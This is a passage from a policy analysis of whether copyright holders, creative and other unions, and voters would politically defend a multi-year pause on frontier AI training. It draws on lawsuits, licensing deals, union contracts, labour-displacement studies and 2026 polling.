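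A spokesman for the Times replied that "both AI and creators can thrive" if AI companies pay fairly for what they use (Boston 25 News, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*). OpenAI could meet that objection by paying for the work it uses.

The newspaper's original complaint did go further, asking the court to order the destruction of every model and training set that contained its articles. Destruction would hurt OpenAI more than a pause would, because a pause leaves existing models in use. But OpenAI could then train a replacement on articles it had paid for, which a pause would forbid.

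Publishers have a financial reason to want OpenAI to stay rich. American law usually sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work, if the owner registered it in time. If all 10.8 million works qualified, damages would be at least $8.1 billion, though courts may count many articles as parts of one work, which would lower the total. A pause that sharply reduced OpenAI's value would make that money harder to collect.

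In music, the same companies are both suing and licensing. The major labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio in 2024. Warner now has licensing deals with both, and Universal has one with Udio. Sony, the only major label without a Udio deal, sued Udio again in July, according to Moon (2026) in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*.

Suno trained its latest model, v6, on music licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, and on data from its users. Universal and Sony sued in September, arguing that the user data came from older models built on recordings Suno had copied without permission. Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* reports that their claim covers 60,202 recordings and could reach $9 billion. That works out at the legal maximum of $150,000 a recording. Muyskens (2026), in *AI Music Startup Wants Labels' Second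 IP Suit Paused*, reports that Suno asked the court on 30 October to put the case on hold until after key rulings in the labels' earlier suit.

Universal licenses one music generator, Udio, while suing another, Suno, so it probably objects more to Suno's conduct and terms than to the technology. A pause would cover only the most capable general-purpose models, not music generators, so the labels could keep suing and licensing Suno and Udio as before.

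Disney came closest to joining the AI industry. In December 2025 it agreed to let users of Sora, OpenAI's video app, generate clips of its characters, and it planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Three months later OpenAI closed Sora and the deal collapsed, including the investment (Inverse, *Disney's Latest Non-Deal Could Signal A Major AI Vibe Shift*). Disney said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms" (Flook, *Disney's $1B AI Deal Goes Bust as OpenAI Announces Sora Shutdown*).

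Disney has kept its word. In October it was recruiting most of the staff of the bankrupt chatbot company Character.AI, with a budget of $180 million, according to Lang (2026), in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*. In November it announced a partnership with Adobe to build generative models tailored to Disney's properties (Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). These specialised models would probably fall outside a pause too. But if the OpenAI deal had survived, a pause would have reduced the value of Disney's own shares.

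### The British fight over data mining

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the bulk copying of works so that computers can analyse them. The exception would have let AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner opted out.

The creative industries lobbied hard against the government's opt-out plan. Elton John and Dua Lipa objected publicly, as did PRS for Music, which collects songwriters' royalties (Mondaq's *Opt-out Cop-out?*). A coalition of publishers that included the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* complained that AI companies were already using journalism without permission or payment (City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash*). Many technology companies wanted a copyright exception but feared that too many owners would opt out (Mondaq's *Where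 Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?*).

The government's compromise therefore had little support. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, of about 10,100 people and organisations that answered the government's online survey, 3 per cent supported the compromise, 7 per cent wanted no change and 88 per cent wanted the law to require a licence in every case. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many responses repeated or built on templates that campaigners had distributed. That makes the survey a poor measure of public opinion, but it is good evidence that the creative industries can mobilise thousands of people over a technical point of law.

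In that report, published on 18 March 2026, the government dropped its preference for the opt-out and proposed no new law. It would leave licensing to the market and work with industry on voluntary good practice for disclosure. Less than two weeks earlier, a House of Lords committee had asked for more, urging a "licensing-first" approach and rejecting any broad new exception, according to DLA Piper (2026). In Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*, Ed Newton-Rex, a prominent commentator on AI and copyright, said the government was merely putting off a decision.

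The government was still putting off a decision in the autumn. The chair of the culture committee had to write to ask which minister was now responsible (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, convened a summit in Manchester on draft principles for permission, attribution and enforcement, but had not set out a clear policy (Lewis Silkin's *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026)). Technology companies were still lobbying for a copyright exception in December, according to the Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett (News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026)).

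The creative industries blocked a change they disliked but have not yet won the disclosure law they want. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that existing policy has the advantage. If a pause became law, the creative industries' skill at blocking change would be useful in defending it. But they would have less reason to defend a pause than they had to fight the opt-out, because repealing a pause would not directly threaten their income.

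Even the strictest option the government offered, requiring a licence in every case, would not have amounted to a pause. A rich developer could buy the licences, and others could train abroad, as most already do. One question in Getty Images' case against Stability AI is whether developers may then bring such models into Britain. The law firm Lewis Silkin does not expect the Court of Appeal to rule until 2027.

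Alsup's ruling suggests that American courts will not slow frontier AI by making training data too expensive, though some supporters of a pause may hope they will. He found that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At an assumed $10 a copy, five million books would cost $50 million before scanning, which any frontier developer could afford. Other judges could disagree, since his ruling does not bind them.

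### What a pause would leave untouched

Most copyright claims concern what AI companies have already done or what existing models do every day. Anthropic owes authors for the books it pirated even if it never trains another model. If a court found that OpenAI had infringed the Times's copyright by training GPT-4, a later ban on training would not cancel the damages.

An existing model can also infringe copyright in itself. In July 2026 a court in Munich ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It found that Suno's model contained retrievable copies of songs such as "Daddy Cool", and that storing them was unlawful even if no user saw them. The court ordered Suno to stop and to disclose its revenues, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*. Suno plans to appeal. If other courts applied the same reasoning to chatbots, a company could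 infringe copyright years into a pause by keeping an old model in service.

News publishers similarly complain that they are losing readers to chatbots. Microsoft found that people clicked through to the sites of the Times and the *Daily News* 83 to 93 per cent less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its search engine, according to filings described in Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. Copilot could keep answering readers' questions during a pause.

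A long pause would gradually make training less important in copyright disputes. American copyright holders have three years to sue over an infringement, although many courts start counting only when the holder discovers it. By the fifth year of a pause, holders would have settled most claims about past training, lost them or missed the deadline. New lawsuits would mostly concern what existing models produce, which a pause would not change.

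### What a publisher would lose and gain

How a pause affects licence income depends on what the copyright holder's contract pays for. Suppose a publisher has ordinary revenue of $200 million a year and expects another $10 million a year from a frontier AI company, and then a five-year pause begins.

| What the AI company pays for | Five years without a pause | Five years with a pause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
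| Each training run, at $5M, with two runs a year | $50M | $0 | $50M |
| Training and chatbot answers, at $10M a year; two years remain, then it renews for answers alone at $4M a year | $50M | $32M | $18M |
| Chatbot answers alone, at $10M a year | $50M | $50M | $0 |

A pause on training would immediately end all AI income for a publisher paid per training run. A publisher paid when its articles are used in answers would lose nothing, because people would still ask existing models about the news.

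But a pause could also protect the publisher's ordinary revenue. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, wrote in an internal document that its products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work and would become more so as they improved, according to Digiday. Suppose each year of improvement would cost the publisher a further 2 per cent of its ordinary revenue. Over five years it would lose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 per cent, which add up to 30 per cent of one year's revenue, or $60 million. A pause that prevented this would be worth more than even the $50 million contract. If each year of improvement cost only 1 per cent, the pause would save $30 million, and a publisher paid by the training run would be $20 million worse off overall with the pause.

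This arithmetic probably overstates the value of a pause to publishers. During a pause, companies would keep building better news products on existing models, and those products would take readers too. Licence income is also nearly all profit, whereas lower costs partly offset the loss of subscription revenue.

Even so, a real publisher might gain financially from a pause. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for AI rights, which is at most about 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. If a pause eliminated the whole fee for five years, the Times would still break even as long as each year of better models would otherwise have cut its annual revenue by at least a further third of a per cent.

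If large publishers could gain this much, it is surprising that none of them campaigns for a pause. One explanation is that a pause would protect every publisher, including those that did nothing to win it, while a licence fee or damages award goes only to the publisher that fights for it. Publishers also have good reason to think they can win payment sooner than a pause, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have all signed licences with publishers. A publisher that uses AI in its newsroom may also want better models.

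### Holders who do not want a licence

Some copyright holders have turned down the money on offer, but many of them are hoping for more. About 350 authors left the Anthropic settlement, some because they objected to it and others because they expected to win more by suing separately. Sony may be refusing to license Udio on principle or as a negotiating position, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

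For other creators, competition matters more than fees. In Collett's survey of British novelists, 51 per cent thought generative AI was likely to replace their work entirely. A $1,500 share of the Anthropic settlement would cover about eight weeks of losses for an author who expects to lose $10,000 a year. Licensing does not solve this, because a model trained only on licensed novels would still compete with novelists who had not licensed theirs.

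American authors have tried to turn this fear into a legal argument called market dilution, which holds that AI-written books could flood the market and harm authors even if none copies a particular book. Alsup rejected the argument in 2025. Two days later another judge, Vince Chhabria, took it seriously in a case against Meta, but he ruled for the company because the authors had offered too little evidence. Several of the briefs OpenAI quotes against the Times attack the argument. If courts accepted it, developers would need permission from far more authors, but they could still train on the work of those who agreed.

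Large copyright holders' deals do not always help the people whose work they sell. Collett's interviewees said a few publishers were reportedly earning millions from AI licences without letting authors opt out. HarperCollins is rumoured to split its fees equally with authors who agree, while Bloomsbury reportedly offers them 20 per cent. The American Federation of Musicians is suing Universal and Warner for a share of what they receive from Suno and Udio, according to MusicRadar's *Suno’s v6 is not a fresh start*. The labels reply that they have no agreement on AI with the union.

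Individual creators are therefore the copyright holders most likely to support a pause. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am asked for something close to a pause when they signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. But they signed as individuals, and no major creative organisation has made a pause its policy.

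Even small creators mostly organise around demands other than a pause. Phelan's petition to the British Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asks for disclosure of training data so that creators can enforce their rights and be paid. It says this "isn't about rejecting technology". It had 10,463 signatures shortly before it closed in October, about a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. Many of the people Collett consulted, who included 19 representatives of creative industry bodies, also want disclosure and help building a licensing market.

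A pause would also give novelists only limited protection, because publishers and readers could keep using existing models, which can write passable fiction. A pause would prevent the competition from getting worse, which would be some help to writers who still earn a living but very little to those who have already lost most of their work.

### Would holders defend a pause?

Record labels and studios would probably ignore a pause, because their main disputes are about specialised generators and existing models. News publishers have the strongest reason to support one, but they would be more likely to endorse it in editorials than to pay lobbyists to defend it. Copyright holders who are paid when AI companies train new models, or who own shares in those companies, would have reason to lobby against a pause.

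If lawmakers wrote a disclosure duty into the pause, copyright holders would fight to keep that clause, and they have the staff to do it for years. Societies such as GEMA and PRS for Music will still exist in the fifth year of the pause, because songwriters need them to collect royalties whatever happens to AI. But a company seeking repeal could offer to keep the disclosure duty and end only the pause.

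Copyright holders' opposition to the pause might well grow as it went on. In the example, a publisher with two years left on its contract loses nothing until the contract ends and then loses $6 million a year, because an AI company that cannot train has no reason to pay for training data. The companies could promise new licences once training resumed, and by then some publishers would want the money.

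## Would unions and workers who fear displacement defend a pause?

Unions are better equipped than activists or copyright holders to stay politically active through a long pause. Their members pay dues for reasons that have little to do with AI policy, and they can bargain over AI again every few years when their contracts come up for renewal. But nearly everything unions ask for concerns how employers use AI, and they could win it while AI companies kept training more capable models. The office workers most exposed to AI mostly have no union, and they could keep losing jobs to existing models during a pause.

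### What writers and performers have won

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won rules about pay and credit. As the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains, AI does not count as a writer, so a studio can't hand someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay only for a rewrite. Studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give to writers and cannot make writers use AI software, though the studios can still use it themselves.

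The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a rule requiring studios to get an actor's permission before making a digital replica of them and to pay the actor for using it. It won less on synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters not based on an identifiable actor. Studios had to notify the union and bargain, but the union got no veto, according to TheWrap's *What SAG-AFTRA’s Contract Gives — And Doesn’t Give — on AI Protection*. Its leaders argued that a weak clause was still worth having. "If there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build," one said in Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023).

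Actors negotiated further protections in 2026. Studios could now make a replica of an actor from ordinary footage, without a scan, and the new contract gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones. It also requires consent for AI dubbing into other languages, on films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these terms.

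Synthetic performers became a bigger issue after an AI-generated "actress" called Tilly Norwood caused an outcry in 2025. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", which would make any production using a synthetic performer pay a human actor's wage into a fund. The studios refused. They agreed instead not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define the phrase. If the two sides disagree, an arbitrator can award more in damages than a human would have earned.

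The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, thinks a month of bargaining and the risk of losing will deter most producers. He may be right, though nobody has tested the clause. It comes closer than anything else in these agreements to limiting the technology itself, but it covers only roles that a union actor could have played. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* says no union could negotiate an outright ban on AI.

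Both unions also won the right to written notice when a studio licenses their members' work to train a commercial AI system. They can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment, but they can't block it. The WGA reserves the right to argue that such training is illegal.

Video game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024 and reached a tentative deal eleven months later, according to Kim (2025), in *Screen Actors Guild Reaches Tentative Deal With Video Game Firms*. During the strike, the makers of 80 games signed separate agreements accepting the union's AI terms, which SAG-AFTRA cited as proof that the terms were workable. Under the final agreement, employers must get specific written consent for a replica and pay for AI-generated speech by the line (about ten words). Within 90 days of a game's release, they must also report which characters used replicas. Frankfurt Kurnit's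 *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* notes that tools for animation, noise reduction and pitch adjustment don't require this consent.

The British performers' union Equity came closest to refusing a technology outright. In December 2025 it asked more than 7,700 film and television performers whether they would refuse digital scanning on set. The Independent's *UK actors send firm message over AI usage* reports that 75 per cent of them voted and 99 per cent of those said yes. But Equity used the refusal as a bargaining tactic. BroadwayWorld's *Performers Offered Better AI Protections After Ballot* (2026) reports that Pact, the producers' trade body, improved its offer the next month, and Equity resumed negotiations while keeping the threat of a formal strike ballot.

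Equity then said in June that it would accept nothing less on AI than the American deal (Wiggin, *AI and the creative industries*). It announced an agreement on 17 November (Creamer, 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers*), and members have until 30 November to vote on it. The terms include payment for replicas and separate consent for each project, but no direct protection against using performances to train AI (UA.News, *Actors in Britain to gain right to payment for digital replicas*). Performers who feared that their scans would train a replacement got control over the scans but postponed the question of training.

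| Agreement | Expires | Main AI terms | Limit on the technology itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA, film and television | 1 May 2030 | Pay, credit, disclosure, notice of training licences | None |
| SAG-AFTRA, film and television | 30 June 2030 | Consent and pay for replicas, notice of training licences | Synthetic performers must add "significant additional value" |
| SAG-AFTRA, video games | 31 October 2028 | Written consent, pay per line, usage reports | None |
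| Equity and Pact, British film and television | After three years, if members approve it | Consent for each project, pay for replicas | None |
| Equity, Welsh-language television | End of 2027 | Informed consent for digital recreation | None |

Nation.Cymru's *Welsh TV performers secure landmark AI protections in new industry agreement* describes the Welsh agreement, which members approved unanimously in May. All five could operate unchanged even if frontier companies released a new model every month.

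### Why unions keep working on AI

Unions fund by-product lobbying with their members' dues. The WGA's western branch charges each member $100 a year plus 1.5 per cent of what they earn from writing, so a writer who earns $100,000 pays $1,600. Four hundred such writers would pay $640,000, as much as the two main PauseAI organisations have to spend in a year. Most of the dues go on negotiating and enforcing contracts, but some pay for researchers and lawyers who can work on AI.

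The WGA's record suggests that unions act on AI policy steadily. Its AI page lists eleven policy actions between October 2023 and November 2026, including letters to studio heads, support for bills and briefs to courts. Six date from 2024 and 2025, when the union had no main film and television contract to negotiate. An AI task force at its sister branch, WGA East, meets every month, according to WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the eleven actions concern copyright or the disclosure of training data, and none appears to seek a limit on how capable AI models become.

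Bargaining also gives unions a timetable that does not depend on the news. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) recounts that the union began meeting with members in 2025 to prepare for its 2026 contract. If a five-year pause began in January 2027, the video game agreement would expire in the pause's second year and both Hollywood agreements in its fourth. Each time, union staff would have to find out how AI was affecting their members' work and decide what to ask for. The studios have made these negotiations slightly less frequent by persuading both Hollywood unions to accept four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones.

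A union can do all this while most of its members pay little attention. Only about 19 per cent of those eligible voted on SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract, according to the Associated Press's *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026), compared with the 75 per cent who answered Equity's question about scanning. Turnout was low partly because the result was in little doubt. A group like PauseAI would be in serious trouble if four-fifths of its supporters lost interest, but a union can still collect dues from members who do.

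The workers who fund unions can still limit what union leaders do. A 1988 Supreme Court ruling lets American private-sector workers who have to pay a union refuse to fund political work unrelated to bargaining. A 2018 ruling freed public employees from having to pay unions at all. Few people give up membership over a single policy, but a costly campaign for a pause would be easy to criticize for members who wanted the money spent on winning higher wages.

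Displacement could also reduce the union income that pays for political work. When dues are a percentage of earnings, a 30 per cent fall in members' paid work cuts the income from those dues by 30 per cent. In October 2026 SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, responded to members who were struggling to pay their dues because they couldn't find enough work. "No agreement can make studios produce more or make audiences watch," he said in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*. The shortage of work has several causes besides AI, including cuts in production after the streaming boom.

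A union also loses its main weapon, the strike, if employers can keep working without its members. This explains why the American film, video game and British agreements all restrict the use of replicas during a strike. Unions therefore have their own reason to care about AI, as well as their members' reasons. But they can protect the strike with a contract clause.

The creative unions have one good reason to want a pause. AI changed enough between 2023 and 2026 that SAG-AFTRA had to rewrite the rules it had won in 2023. A union that signs a contract in 2026 must guess what AI will do in 2030, and it would guess better if the models stayed the same. But a pause might do little to slow the specialised video and voice generators that actors worry about most.

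### Drivers, dockworkers and nurses

Other unions have fought automation for longer than the actors have, and some have won much stricter limits. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts, shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. Its new contract runs until 30 September 2030 and bans fully automated port equipment. Employers may add semi-automated cranes, but they must create a job for each one.

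The dockworkers could win this ban because ships have to come to a port and a few thousand people can stop them from unloading. A bank that replaces its call centre with software has no such bottleneck. The ban applies to equipment on the docks, whoever makes it and however advanced it is. If every frontier company doubled the size of its models, the contract would protect the dockworkers it covers just as well.

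The Teamsters, an American union with about 1.3 million members, many of them drivers, have tried to get similar protection from legislators. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The bills would have kept a driver's job in each truck without restricting research on driverless vehicles or language models. A pause would probably not cover most driverless systems anyway, nor would it probably cover music generators.

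Nurses' demands come closer to the argument for a pause. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, wants hospitals to show that an AI system is safe and effective before using it on patients, and wants nurses to be able to overrule it. Supporters of a pause similarly want AI companies to prove that a model is safe before training it. But a hospital could meet the nurses' demands one product at a time, and a model that made fewer mistakes would make this easier.

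Licensed professions can restrict AI without a strike. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers, though therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Doctors and lawyers could ask for similar rules, and their associations have the money and legal standing to defend them for decades. Workers outside unions can therefore be organised too, but these professions, like unions, have an easier way to protect their work than stopping frontier training.

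### Where the labour federations stand

The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, represents about 15 million workers. In October 2025 it launched a "workers first" programme on AI, which calls for stronger bargaining rights, retraining, transparency and limits on surveillance and automated decisions about staff. Its Californian branch sponsored a bill to stop employers from relying only on software to fire or discipline people, but Newsom vetoed it that October. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that also focuses on how employers use AI to hire, manage and dismiss workers.

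No major union or federation appears to have made a pause on frontier development its own policy. SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a joint statement that PauseAI also supports. But an endorsement takes little effort, and none of the three has since made a halt in training a central demand in bargaining or lobbying.

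One obstacle is that some unions gain from the AI boom. Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers build data centres, and their unions have welcomed the work. Under a pause, companies could still build data centres and would still need computers to run existing models, but they would need fewer. An electrician who expected two years of well-paid overtime on a cancelled site would have a much more concentrated interest than a clerk who might lose a job to a future model. A federation that represents both would find it easier to ask for retraining than for a pause.

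Some unions also work with AI companies. The AFL-CIO formed a partnership with Microsoft in 2023 to give workers a voice in AI development. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, to train teachers to use AI. The union still often criticises technology companies. But companies are unlikely to fund training in products that they think a union wants to stop, so a union that valued the money would have to consider the risk of losing it before lobbying for a pause.

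### Few of the most exposed workers have a union

About 10 per cent of American employees belong to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The rate is about a third in the public sector and just under 6 per cent in the private sector. Roughly half of all members work for some level of government.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) measured exposure to AI by having people and a language model assess the tasks in each occupation. A task counted as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. The paper estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half. Exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs, since they might just produce more.

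The table sets broad levels of exposure beside approximate union membership.

| Occupation group | Union members | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | Under 5% | High |
| Business and finance | About 5% | High |
| Office and administrative support | 5–10% | High |
| Education and libraries | Over 30% | Medium |
| Nursing and other healthcare practice | 10–20% | Medium |
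| Driving and moving goods | 10–20% | Low |
| Construction | 10–20% | Low |

Most workers with the strongest unions are not the ones with the most to fear from language models. Teachers are the main exception. AI can draft a lesson plan or mark an essay, and teachers' unions are large, well funded and experienced in politics. But a primary school still needs an adult in the room, and most teachers work for school boards that answer to voters. They have less reason than translators to expect to lose their jobs to the next generation of models.

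Exposed workers could organise as they became more frightened. Some video game developers and journalists have formed unions in recent years, partly because their jobs were insecure. But organising is slow, and American employers often resist it fiercely. It is also difficult to start a union in an office where managers are already planning redundancies.

The mismatch is much smaller in some other countries. Most employees in Sweden and Denmark belong to a union, including many engineers, clerks and bank staff. Swedish white-collar unions have usually accepted new technology in return for retraining and help finding new jobs, which employers fund through joint councils. Their example suggests that even if American office workers were as well organised as Swedish ones, they might use their strength to win similar help rather than to defend a pause.

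### What has happened to young workers

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their first estimate, a year earlier, was 13 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use monthly payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and track how many people of each age work in each group since late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the 2025 paper, employment fell among young workers in exposed jobs such as programming and customer service, but held steady or grew among older workers in the same jobs. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI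 to automate tasks, rather than to learn or check their work.

If young people in exposed occupations would have held 1,000 jobs had their employment kept pace with that of their peers, the 19 per cent gap means that they hold 810. Employers didn't necessarily dismiss 190 people, because they may never have advertised many of the missing jobs. The title of the update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the gap applies to a small part of the workforce.

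Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. A change in American tax law that year also made it more expensive to employ software developers. Programmers are highly exposed to AI and concentrated in these companies, so their job losses could easily look like an effect of AI.

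Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing workers inside the same firm in the same month. If high interest rates force a firm to shrink all its departments equally, the comparison removes the effect. They also found a similar pattern when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. The method works less well when a firm cuts junior programmers before junior cleaners for some other reason, perhaps because programmers take longer to train and their work pays off later.

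Other studies have found mixed results. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) used employment histories from about 285,000 American firms and found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, mostly because of slower hiring. In Denmark, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of AI use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours, but its data end in 2024, when the tools were much weaker. The American evidence seems strong enough to show that something is wrong in entry-level hiring. AI is probably part of the reason, but it isn't yet clear how large a part.

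The way these jobs disappear may affect support for a pause as much as the number lost. A dismissed worker knows when the job ended, and has an employer to blame and former colleagues to organize with. A graduate who sends 200 applications and gets no reply doesn't know which of the jobs AI replaced, and has no workplace in which to join a union. The group also changes constantly, because a graduate who is 23 when a pause begins will probably have found other work by its fifth year.

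### Job losses during a pause

Employers could keep adopting existing models for many years during a pause. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David notes that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that their share took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around the motors before they got most of the benefit. Businesses can install software much faster than motors, but they still have to reorganise work, check for errors and wait for contracts to end.

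To illustrate this difficulty, suppose an occupation has one million jobs, and existing models could replace 10 per cent of them if every employer used the models fully. If employers are 20 per cent of the way to full use when a pause begins, 20,000 jobs have already gone. If they reach 80 per cent five years later, the total will be 80,000.

Now suppose that, without a pause, better models could have replaced 20 per cent of the jobs by the fifth year. At the same rate of adoption, 160,000 jobs would have been lost, so the pause has saved 80,000. But the people who kept those jobs cannot tell that they would have lost them, while 60,000 others have lost theirs since the pause began. A politician who had promised that a pause would protect workers would have to explain those losses at the next election.

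The example assumes that employers adopt AI at the same speed in both cases. They might adopt it more slowly during a pause, because existing models would not be good enough for some jobs. They might also adopt it faster, because a firm that has put off buying an AI system in the expectation of a better one in six months would have less reason to wait. Developers would also keep building tools around existing models, which could raise the share of jobs that the models can replace. On the other hand, cheaper services might attract enough new customers for firms to keep more of their staff.

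How much a worker gains from a pause depends on how close today's models are to doing the job. A customer service agent whose employer is already installing a chatbot would gain very little. A roofer has little to fear from existing language models or their immediate successors. A senior accountant might gain a great deal if she still has to check the work of current models but would not have to check that of the next ones. People like her have the strongest economic reason to defend a pause, and they rarely belong to a union.

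Workers may also fail to recognise their own interest in a pause. An experienced accountant who uses AI to do the work of two junior colleagues has probably become more productive, and perhaps better paid. She would give money or time to prevent the next model only if she believed it threatened her, and a successful pause would keep that model from ever appearing.

### Would workers defend it?

Some unions and workers would defend a pause. A union that had campaigned for one might not want to admit failure, and the extra time would help unions that have contracts to negotiate. Because the models would not have changed, the WGA could see in 2030 which clauses had worked and ask for better ones. Workers in heavily unionised jobs that AI could not yet do, such as teaching, might also come to see the pause as protection against losing their jobs later.

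Most unions would probably put more effort into limits on the use of AI than into defending a pause. Members who are losing work to an existing model want to know what the union will do about it this year. The union can demand notice, severance pay, minimum staffing or a rule that a person must make the final decision, and it can win these from an employer without waiting for Congress. If it succeeds, members will know that the union won these protections. It would have much more trouble showing them what they gained from a pause it had helped to keep in force.

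Limits on use would also put unions in conflict with AI companies during a pause. With no new models to sell, the companies would depend on selling more of their existing ones, and a rule that slowed adoption in hospitals or offices would reduce their income. Unions might therefore be useful allies for supporters of the pause against these companies, even if they never lobbied to keep the training ban.

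Displaced workers could also decide that the pause had failed them. A call-centre worker who lost her job in the third year of the pause would be unlikely to demonstrate for a law that was supposed to protect it. She might blame the companies and ask for stricter rules, or conclude that politicians had stopped medical progress and saved nobody's job. Which explanation she heard more often would depend partly on whether she had a union to explain what had happened.

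Lawmakers could tax the use of existing models during a pause and put the money into a fund for displaced workers. A tax that raised $10 billion a year could pay $20,000 each to 500,000 people. Unions would fight hard to keep payments of that size, as they do for pensions and unemployment insurance. But Congress could keep the fund while letting training resume, just as it could keep a disclosure duty for copyright holders. The payments would make workers defend the pause itself only if ending the pause also ended the payments. Unions would have good reason to oppose that condition, since their members would need the money even more once better models arrived.

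## Can voters and data-centre neighbours make up for weak organisation?

An accountant with no union still has a vote, and so do most of the other people who would benefit from a pause. American voters are mostly hostile to AI, and a politician who openly ended a pause might lose votes. But few voters rank AI among their main concerns, and they would probably think about it less if a pause worked. People who live near data centres are better organised, and they have beaten very rich companies in local votes. But they complain mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land, and companies could settle most of these complaints without giving up frontier training.

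### What voters think of AI

In NBC's exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than it helps, according to NDTV Profit. In an October poll of all adults by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The gap between the two polls may come from their wording, or from differences between voters and non-voters.

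The same adults split almost evenly when asked in the October poll about their own lives, with 50 per cent saying that AI is good for them. At least 7 per cent must therefore think it is bad for society but good for them personally. These people might support limits on AI in a survey and still resent a law that kept a better model from them.

Most people's fears also differ from those that lead activists to demand a pause. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64 per cent of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is compatible with the October result on extinction, because someone can think a threat somewhat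 likely without calling the risk high.

### How much AI weighs in a vote

Salience, the weight an issue has in voters' decisions, is harder to measure than opinion. The highest figure for 2026 comes from the NBC exit poll, in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But in an October NBC poll cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), only 3 per cent thought AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country.

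Other measures fall between these two. Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, after its salience rose as much in one week as in the previous year. Navigator, a polling project aligned with Democrats, reportedly found that the share of people naming AI as a priority had risen from 7 to 21 per cent. In a spring survey, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6 per cent of senior congressional staff had named AI and data centres among the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November.

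| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether the issue was a crucial or major factor in a vote | 56% |
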